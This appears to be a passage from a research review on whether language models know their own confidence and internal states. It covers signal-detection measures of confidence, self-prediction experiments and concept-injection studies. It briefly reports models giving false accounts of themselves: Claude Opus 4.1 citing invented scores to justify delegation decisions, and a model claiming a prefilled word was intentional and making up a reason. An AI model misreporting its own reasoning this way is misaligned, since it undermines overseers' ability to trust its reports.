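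One use of confidence is to decide which questions to leave unanswered. Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest token probabilities. Accuracy rose by 26.3 points for the Llama 3 base model, 24.4 for Llama 3 Instruct and 17.4 for Gemma 2. The rank correlation between meta-I and this gain was 0.80 in the second version of the paper and is 1.00 in the corrected version. With four models, 0.80 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent models, and two random rankings would match perfectly one time in 24. Some correlation is to be expected anyway, because the gain depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

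Meta-I ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC. It also doesn't measure efficiency in the earlier sense, because it depends on task performance. An ideal observer that uses its evidence perfectly, and gives a high rating whenever that evidence is more than 1 from the criterion, has a meta-I of 0.13 when d′ is 2 but only 0.04 when d′ is 1.

### Effects of scale, wording and temperature

Models use only a small part of a confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers to MMLU questions, school maths problems, and questions that invite common misconceptions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the three numbers each model gave most often made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct.

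Because the ratings bunch together, a small change in the cutoff between high and low confidence can reclassify many of them. Dai and Wang convert every rating to a fraction of the scale and count it as high if it exceeds 0.9 or, alternatively, 0.95. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, which it gave 42% of the time. Raising the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.95 changes all of those ratings from high to low.

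Changing the scale can have the same effect. On a scale from 60 to 100, a rating of 95 is (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875 of the way up, which falls below both cuts. A model that kept writing 95 despite the new lower limit would seem to have become less confident. The models largely failed to adapt, and their ratings stayed bunched near the top. GPT-5.2's ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

A scale of 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model. GPT-5.2's ratio rose to 0.95, and the average ratio over these six models and a seventh rose from 0.76 to 0.82. But Dai and Wang calculate d′ from the confidence ratings, so Cacioli's objection to calculating d′ and meta-d′ from the same table seems to apply. Dividing their meta-d′ by their ratio gives a d′ of about 1.9 to 2.0 for every model on the standard scale, though accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%, so the ratio corrects very little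 for differences in accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of the six in accuracy and fifth by the ratio, but it also ranked fifth by AUROC.

The wording of the request had less effect than the scale. When Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, its ratio on MMLU went from 0.94 to 0.93. When they reversed the labels so that the lowest number meant certainty, it went to 0.91. They did not report how these prompts changed the criterion, c. Cacioli measured c using token probabilities and found that a prompt asking for caution moved it by at most 0.11. The prompt also made the two chat models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and lowered their sensitivity.

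Prompts can have a much larger effect on the answer itself. In the missing-"the" task, Servajean and Servajean warned GPT-5 that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. This moved its criterion for choosing between them from −0.03 to −1.43, and a warning about the other answer moved it to 0.77. These are type 1 criteria, which apply to the choice of answer, so they don't show how the warnings would affect confidence ratings. The warnings also changed GPT-5's d′ in this task.

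Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities, which seems likely to move the criterion, but it may also change the answer a model writes. In a hearing test, by contrast, the tone stays the same when the listener becomes more cautious. For the three small models in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli found that c rose with temperature, from about −2.9 at the lowest setting to as high as −1.4, which means the models became less liberal. AUROC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models got more answers wrong.

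The increase in AUROC may be partly due to the method. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli found that meta-I hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1 for three of four models. That analysis covered a narrower range of temperatures, used corrected marking, and sorted the probabilities into bins holding equal numbers instead of bins of equal width. For stated confidence, Dai and Wang found a small effect, with GPT-5.2's ratio on MMLU falling from 0.94 at temperature 0 to 0.91 at temperature 1.

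### Willingness to guess on AA-Omniscience

Some widely quoted figures mostly reflect the criterion. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and lets models decline to answer. It penalises wrong guesses, because marking schemes without a penalty reward models for attempting every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

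Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on an earlier set of questions. It reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the current set. These figures don't establish that Gemini is far better at knowing when it doesn't know something, because the question sets differ and the same model could produce both figures even on a single set.

Suppose a model would get 500 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer all of them, and its confidence in each answer is at one of three levels.

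| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 28 |
| Medium | 190 | 232 |
| Low | 10 | 240 |

If the model answers only when its confidence is high, 28 of its 700 responses that are not correct are wrong answers, a rate of 4%. If it also answers at medium confidence, 260 of its 510 responses that are not correct are wrong answers, a rate of 51%. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in both cases.

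The rate is close to a type 2 false alarm rate, with answering in place of high confidence. Calculating sensitivity also requires the hit rate, the proportion of potentially correct answers that the model chose to give. The test can't provide this because nobody knows what the model would have answered on the questions it declined. Researchers could find out by making it answer those questions too.

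Accuracy gives a partial check. A model with no insight could reach a rate of 4% by declining about 92% of the same questions at random, but it would get only about 4% of the 1,000 questions right. In the example, the more willing model gets 49% right and the more cautious one 30%. A model that gives fewer wrong answers without losing right ones has probably done more than raise its criterion. Artificial Analysis found this change between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, where the rate fell from 92% to 51% with no loss of accuracy. However, the newer model might just know more and decline more often.

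### Judging the question instead of oneself

All of these measures share a more basic limit. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and their difficulty is often clear from reading them. A model may therefore be rating how hard the questions are without using any information about itself, like the hypothetical subject D.

Differences in question difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose an outsider who hasn't seen a model's answers sorts the questions into five equal groups by difficulty, and the model gets 98%, 92%, 80%, 60% and 35% of them right. If the outsider assigns one confidence rating to each group, with higher ratings for easier groups, the AUROC is 0.82, which is higher than any of the 33 models in Cacioli's atlas achieved. Meta-d′ has the same weakness. Token probabilities come from inside the model, but they may also be lower on questions that would be hard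 for any model.

A comparison in Cacioli's atlas is consistent with this explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 got 80 questions wrong while stating a confidence of at least 70. Its successor, Opus 4.5, answered 35% of these correctly. On the ones it got wrong, its average confidence was 81.2, compared with 89.1 for the older model. Cacioli interprets this drop as better monitoring.

But the newer model's confidence also fell on the questions it now got right, from 85.7 to 77.9. On these 80 questions it was slightly less confident when it was right than when it was wrong. It may have recognised them as tricky without knowing which of its answers were correct. The sample is small and unusual, though, and over the whole test Opus 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.798. Comparing its confidence with that of a predictor that sees only the questions would show how much of that score comes from the questions.

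## Comparing a model's self-knowledge with what an outsider could infer

A model's confidence ratings may only reflect how hard the questions look. One way to check is to give an outsider the same text and measure how well it predicts the model's behaviour or internal states. If the outsider does as well as the model, the comparison doesn't show that the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that the outsider lacks. The model might still have such access, since two predictors can reach the same score in different ways. If the model does better, privileged access is one possible explanation.

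The outsider can be a second language model or a simple classifier that is given only the text. For a fair comparison, it needs to be capable enough and have enough examples of the model's behavior. Otherwise, almost any model will look introspective.

### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers. A typical question was what the second character of the model's response would be if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then checked each prediction by giving the model the unfinished sentence in a separate conversation.

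At first, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The team therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They then trained other models to serve as outsiders, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

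| Model being predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Outsider's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, so general ability can't explain the advantage. Giving GPT-4o more data didn't help much. In a separate analysis, its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

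The training examples gave only each model's most likely answer, but the trained models also learned something about their less likely answers. For example, if a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". On questions like this, Llama's average error was 8.7 after training on its own answers, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 for the outsider.

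Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a fixed self-description, its predictions would have kept matching the old behaviour. The training could have altered the answers and the predictions separately, but a model seems unlikely to store details such as the second character of answers it has never written.

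The advantage disappeared on harder questions. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. Llama predicted whether it would be swayed by follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

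Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. They propose that a model's middle layers compute the answer it would write, "Fuji", and later layers extract the "u". This would explain the trouble with long outputs, because a model can't compute a whole film review before writing its first word. Self-simulation would count as privileged access, but it needs no second-order processing, for the reasons Singh and colleagues gave earlier.

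### Near-identical models as outsiders

GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly only because different training data gave it different associations, in which case a model more similar to Llama would do better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with 21 open models ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. (Some of the same researchers ran the temperature experiments described earlier.) Some of the models were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random seed.

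One study used pairs of sentences in which a small difference makes one sentence ungrammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better, or whether each is acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies. If a model introspects, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

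The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, whether measured by their replies or by the probabilities they assigned. But on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's replies matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of nearly identical or otherwise related models. For unrelated models, the correlation was only 0.03 lower. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave similar results, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer.

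Comparing a model with a near-twin can miss real access. Suppose a model's replies were a noisy readout of its own probabilities that correlated with them at 0.20, and its twin's probabilities correlated with its own at 0.95. The replies would then correlate with the twin's probabilities at 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the model would seem to have almost no advantage. Under the same assumption, the correlation should fall in proportion to similarity for less similar models. In the grammar experiment, though, the replies' correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was about 0.05 higher than similarity predicted, so a simple readout doesn't fit the results either.

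In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey takes a position between the two teams, arguing that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't demonstrate awareness of their own processing.

### Why later comparisons disagree

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without any fine-tuning predicted their own behavior better overall than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model predicts a particular word of its own reply, predicts what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, identifies which of several similar prompts produced a reply, and writes clues from which a fresh copy of itself must guess a secret word.

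The comparison does not control for similarity between models. Naphade and colleagues also describe the outsiders' score in two ways, as the average of all the other models and as the average of the best-scoring ones. The second average would be much harder to beat. The clue task adds little because every model they list scored above 90%.

Their most striking result is that, on the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would decide after reasoning was much closer to its eventual decision than its immediate answer was. But this compares two answers from the same model and involves no outsider. Asking a model to predict the outcome of careful reasoning may simply make it answer more carefully. In Qwen3-32B, the prompt spread attention over more of the text, which Naphade and colleagues suspect leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

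Two other studies also have conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of the advantage may come from access to the model's written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. For both models, the outsider's predictions were as accurate as the model's own.

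Fine-tuning explains only part of the disagreement. Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning, but Naphade and colleagues found an advantage without it, and *Would this change your answer?* found none even after fine-tuning.

The type of question may matter more. Self-prediction works best when a model can compute a short answer and report a property of it. Predicting whether a hint or a follow-up would change an answer requires comparing two answers, and an outsider can learn a model's general tendencies from examples. When a grammar question puts two sentences in the same prompt, the model processes the second with the first in context, so it may never compute the probability of each sentence on its own, which its reply should match.

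This explanation is tentative, and *Would this change your answer?* cites another study that did find privileged access in predictions about hints. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Labels computed from a model's own activations

Predicting an answer tests access to activations only indirectly. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this access more directly in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* by adapting neurofeedback, in which people watch a score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the activations in one layer into a single vector, h, and calculated a score, w · h, which measures how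 far h points in a chosen direction w. They then labelled each sentence 0 or 1 depending on its score.

The model then saw a series of labeled sentences and had to label a new one, without being told what the labels meant. For one of the directions, Ji-An and colleagues used a probe that separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them.

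Accuracy rose with the number of examples. The model learned the moral direction fastest, and it did better on the early principal components than on the later ones. Its accuracy remained well below that of an ideal observer that could use the activations themselves. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

But the label depends on the activations, which depend on the sentence. In the moral case, anyone who works out that a label of 1 means "wrong" can label new sentences without access to the model.

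To test this explanation, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. This produced an arbitrary direction that still gave every sentence a definite score, but the score no longer matched the sentence's moral meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label. For the principal components, the team trained simple classifiers on input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. With the same number of examples as the model, these classifiers were at least as accurate.

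The shuffling result doesn't prove that models lack access, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples for other reasons, such as activations varying little along it. The classifiers are stronger evidence against the original interpretation, because they show that success on the principal components required no privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* argues that superficial mechanisms could also explain the results of experiments in which Ji-An and colleagues asked models to control their activations.

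### Predicting the strength of a belief

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied a state that is harder to guess from the text. They asked factual questions while suggesting a false answer, such as New York for the capital of France, and measured how strongly each answer was represented in the model's activations as it reasoned.

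To do this, they copied the activations at one position into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model then wrote about Paris. They call the resulting measure belief dominance:

BD = (1/(N × L)) Σ ψ

Here N is the number of positions, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the answer appeared and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0.4 means the answer could be recovered from 40% of the places the team checked. The team sorted the scores into low, medium and high. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the model had to predict the label for a new question without answering it.

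Singh and colleagues repeated the task with a classifier that saw only the input embeddings of two names. One version used the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome", and the other used the true and false answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Predictor | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
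| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier, true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on simple properties such as how common the names are. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier was trained on 450 examples and tested on another 450, while the model had only 30 to learn from. The table shows that the names carry enough information to do the task, but not that an outsider would do as well with the same examples.

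Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also had each model predict the other's labels. On questions where the two models' labels differed, each predicted its own labels better than the other's. The information in the names doesn't explain this result, so it is probably the best evidence for privileged access from this type of task. But Llama and Gemma are quite different models, and each may judge from its own training which names are familiar. Those judgments would fit its own labels better even if it had no access to the activations that produced them. Comparing two very similar models would help test this.

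In another test, the researchers added activations that encoded the false answer while leaving the text unchanged. The share of "high" predictions for that answer rose from 17% to 47% in Gemma, while adding an unrelated belief had little effect. The prediction therefore depends on something inside the model. Singh and colleagues reply that the added activations also change how the model represents the names, so a model predicting from the names would respond the same way. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that confirming a second-order mechanism would require studying how the model produces its predictions.

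### Opting out instead of reporting

Singh and colleagues compare this dispute with an older one about animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a test. In Robert Hampton's 2001 study, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining always earned a less appealing food. On some trials they had to take the test. The monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take, so their choices carried information about whether they remembered.

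The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that such behaviour doesn't require an animal to represent its own uncertainty. A weak memory may produce a weak expectation of getting the favourite food. If the guaranteed food is worth 60% as much to the monkey as the favourite, the monkey will decline the test whenever it expects less than a 60% chance of success. It can do this without any belief about its own expectation. Fleming and Daw gave the same kind of first-order explanation for confidence ratings. According to Singh and colleagues, progress on the question eventually required evidence from animals' brains as well as their behaviour.

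*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the idea for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible. The model first gets the teammate's results on 50 other questions. Ackerman had already tested each model on the game's questions, and could therefore check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

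Some questions look difficult to everyone, so Ackerman used partial correlations to remove the effect of visible difficulty. If x is the decision to answer, y is whether the earlier answer was right, and z is a measure of difficulty, the partial correlation is

(rₓᵧ − rₓ_z × rᵧ_z) / √[(1 − rₓ_z²)(1 − rᵧ_z²)]

If x and y have a correlation of 0.30, and each has a correlation of −0.40 with difficulty, their partial correlation controlling for difficulty is (0.30 − 0.16)/0.84, or about 0.17. Ackerman controlled for subject, answer type, question length and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

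The partial correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Many models scored above zero on at least one set, but few did so on all four. Newer models generally did better. Token probabilities were available for some models, and Ackerman used them to measure how uncertain each model had been between the options in the earlier test. This uncertainty predicted the models' decisions better, with a partial correlation of almost 0.5 for the best model.

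Delegation was often a better guide to a model's uncertainty than its stated confidence. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings usually depended more on visible difficulty and less on their earlier uncertainty. The models' explanations were even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its decisions with made-up scores, writing in one reply that it had got 11 of the first 50 questions right and in another that it had got 32.

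The models made poor use of what they knew. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Nearly 30% of the visible cues that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. An interim report on the project, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, also found that some models were biased, with Grok 3 delegating too often and GPT-4.1 too rarely.

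Carruthers's explanation applies here too. If no answer is very likely, "delegate" may be the most likely token even if the model doesn't represent its own uncertainty. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first gave only its decision, then saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect shrank but didn't disappear, so direct competition between tokens is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the strength of a potential answer inside the model could still determine the decision.

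The controls cover only the signs of difficulty that Ackerman measured. A second model, trained to predict which questions the first would get wrong, might find other signs. Binder and colleagues report that Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2022, with mixed but generally positive results for models' knowledge of themselves.

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, repeats a question from the earlier test without showing the model its previous answer. A message tells the model that this answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. Some answers change whenever the prompt changes, so as a baseline Ackerman also told models that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers after that message and 60% in the game, its score is (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.5. The best models scored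 around 0.5.

A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options, or becoming less consistent. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 changed their answers in ways that none of these strategies explained. For example, when they switched, they favoured the option they had ranked second in the earlier test.

The game resembles GY's exclusion task, but GY was drawn towards the answer he was meant to avoid, whereas these models could sometimes avoid the answer they would have given. Ackerman did not test whether they were avoiding their own answer in particular or the one that most models would give. Testing this would require questions on which those two answers differ.

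## Changing a model's internal state and asking whether it notices

Outsiders can often infer much of what a model reports about itself from the model's text. To rule this out, researchers can change the model's activations without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey did this through "concept injection", adding vectors that represent concepts to the activations of Claude models and asking the models whether they noticed anything. Much of the later research has repeated the experiment or disputed what it measured.

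### How the experiment works

Lindsey made the "all caps" vector from two prompts chosen by hand. For the main experiments, Lindsey used one method to make vectors for 50 random words, including "bread", "oceans" and "secrecy". For "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations in one layer, at the last token before its reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for other words, which removed what the prompts have in common and left a vector, v, for what is specific to bread. To inject the vector during a different conversation, Lindsey replaced the activations h in the same layer with h + αv, where α is the injection strength.

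That conversation starts with a message telling the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher fills in "Ok" as the model's reply, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model answers. A sham trial is identical except that the researcher injects nothing.

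Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injected concept and then named the right one. The detection claim had to come first so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own earlier words.

### What the Claude models reported

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, more often than the other models. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 sham trials. (A model with a true false alarm rate of 3% would manage that about one time in twenty, so the real rate is low but may not be zero.)

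The 20% success rate applies to favourable conditions. Lindsey tried injecting concepts at many layers and strengths, and success peaked about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers. When the injection was at a later layer, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought. Very strong injections made its replies incoherent. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best.

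When Lindsey left out the opening explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

Lindsey also injected vectors with no obvious meaning. The model detected no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it detected only 9 in 100. It detected subtracted concept vectors about as often as added ones, but at twice the strength. The words it reported in these trials, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. So a model can apparently detect a change without having a concept to name.

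Post-training made a large difference. Models that had only been pretrained often reported thoughts on sham trials, and none scored above zero overall once Lindsey subtracted these false alarms. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which were post-trained differently to minimise refusals. Some gave many false alarms too, but the helpful-only versions of three older models still did significantly better on injection trials than on sham ones.

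### Injected concepts, written text and words the model didn't choose

Injection might work like a hallucination, making the model process its text as though it contained the injected word. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept at the tokens of a sentence and used separate prompts to ask models to repeat the sentence and to name the word they were thinking about. All the models got both right at rates well above chance, so the injection had not simply overwritten the text.

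The sentence is the more informative half of this test, because the model could produce the injected word from a simple impulse, as in the "love" example. The result also depended on the prompt's wording, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately. Lindsey regards the result as evidence that the ability exists but makes no claim about how general it is.

Another experiment used prefilling, in which a user writes part of Claude's reply for it. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, and prefilled an unrelated answer, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, and it usually called the word an accident. Lindsey repeated the conversation with the vector for "bread" added to the activations before the prefilled word. This time, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made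 up a reason for having thought of it.

Adding the vector later, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect, so the model's answer depended on its activations from before the word appeared. Its claim to have chosen the word was false, but it was based on a state that resembled an intention to say "bread". The answer might have come directly from that state or from an estimate of how well "bread" fitted the altered context. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between these two.

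The effect was strongest when injecting at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

### Whether injection makes any "yes" more likely

Any disturbance inside a model might make its usual answer less likely. The usual answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is no, so a disturbance could lead to more yes answers even if the model detected nothing. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The injections did not make yes answers to these questions more frequent.

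Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that counting answers can hide such an effect. Suppose an injection raises the YES logit by 4 relative to the NO logit on every question. The invented numbers below show the effect on two questions with different starting gaps between the two logits.

| Question | YES minus NO, before | Probability of yes | YES minus NO, after | Probability of yes |
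|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −5 | 0.7% | −1 | 27% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −12 | below 0.01% | −8 | 0.03% |

A model like this would have about a 50% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 sham trials. It would then seem to detect over a quarter of injections, and it would pass Lindsey's control. To rule this out for Claude, a researcher would have to compare the logits themselves or use control questions on which the model is about equally unsure.

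In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at the tokens of one sentence, asked the model whether it had detected a thought there, and compared the logits for YES and NO. With no injection, the NO logit was 3.96 higher. Their strongest injection, in the first layer, narrowed this gap by 3.19. It narrowed the gap by about as much, 3.22, when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the shifts on the two questions had a correlation of 0.999.

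Hahami and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 97.3% at that strongest setting, but they count any shift towards YES as a detection. On average, NO was still ahead by 0.77, which gives YES a probability of only about 32% if the model must choose between them. The yes/no question therefore provides no evidence of detection for this small model. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether larger models are different.

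Sridharan made the same comparison in 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts. The shift on the detection question exceeded the shift on factual questions by an average of 0.013, effectively zero, but the difference varied widely between models. It was 4.14 in Qwen-1.7B, 3.27 in Llama-3B, and about −2.8 in both OLMo-7B and Qwen-32B. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the result for any one of these models, and a worse one for a model outside the sample.

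Sridharan proposes that injection narrows the gap between YES and NO, whichever the model favoured. If so, injection should make a model less certain that the Earth is round, whereas a bias towards yes would make it more certain. To test this, Sridharan asked questions of this kind and an inverted detection question, "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", to which a model that noticed the injection should answer no.

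Qwen-235B's answers to both the detection question and the factual ones shifted towards no, as Sridharan's explanation predicts. Injection made Qwen-14B more inclined to say that nothing had been injected. Mistral-123B shifted towards no on the detection question and towards yes on the factual ones, which is what real detection would look like. When Sridharan plotted the questions individually, the size of the initial gap between YES and NO predicted most of the shift. This supports the explanation as a general tendency, though it doesn't account for every model.

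Evidence from larger models goes partly against the idea that injection creates a general bias towards yes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. They found little sign of such a bias when they asked simple questions whose answer was obviously no. The logit lens showed that injection lowered the probability of yes relative to no on these questions.

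However, questions about the shape of the Earth may be too unlike the detection question to be a good control. Lederman and Mahowald also tried questions that kept the story about a researcher who injects thoughts, but asked Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into *another* model, about which Qwen had no information. In many layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so the story and the disturbance were enough to produce a yes in those layers.

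In other layers, Qwen answered yes more often when the question was about itself. Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on these layers, so the gap between the two questions is partly due to how they chose them. Two further questions provide a fairer check. At one of the chosen settings, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it could feel that it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so some of the effect remains. But Qwen would probably have given a large share of its yes answers whatever the question was about.

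### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's scoring combines detecting an injection with naming the concept, but a model may be able to do one without the other. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its usable replies at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. For Llama, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 sham trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%.

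The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. A model with partial access to the content should sometimes guess something close, such as "rivers" for "oceans". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then fill in a typical word.

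"Apple" does seem to be a typical word for Qwen. When prompted to "Name a word", it gives "apple" a probability of 97%, though this drops to 2.4% for "Pick a random word". Llama almost never outputs "apple" when prompted to name a word, so its tendency to report apples as injected thoughts remains unexplained.

Lederman and Mahowald tested whether naming and detection could vary separately by replacing the "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This hint raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. The effect on naming is unsurprising, since a visible hint would help any guesser. In the sham trials, the models never claimed to detect an injected thought, even though they appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. They evidently weren't basing their claims of detection on odd words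 in their own earlier replies.

Qwen also took longer to give right answers than wrong ones. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while its right ones came after about 15 words when the injection was in an early layer and after 43 at the latest layer tested for this. Its first word was often "yes", indicating that it had detected something. If it had also recognised the concept at that moment, right answers should not have taken longer than wrong ones.

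A test by Sridharan supports the same conclusion. The researcher tells the model that there may be an injected thought about oceans and asks whether it detects one, but injects either "oceans" or an unrelated concept, such as "masquerades". A model that could identify the concept should be more likely to say yes when "oceans" is injected. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

Sridharan takes this as evidence that the reports don't come from the right kind of internal process. That seems too strong, because a "yes" that depends on the presence of a change could be grounded as a report that something happened, even if the model has to guess the rest. Whether it is grounded depends on whether the "yes" reflects the change itself or a general loss of certainty, and the mismatch test can't distinguish the two.

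### Telling an injection from a manipulative prompt

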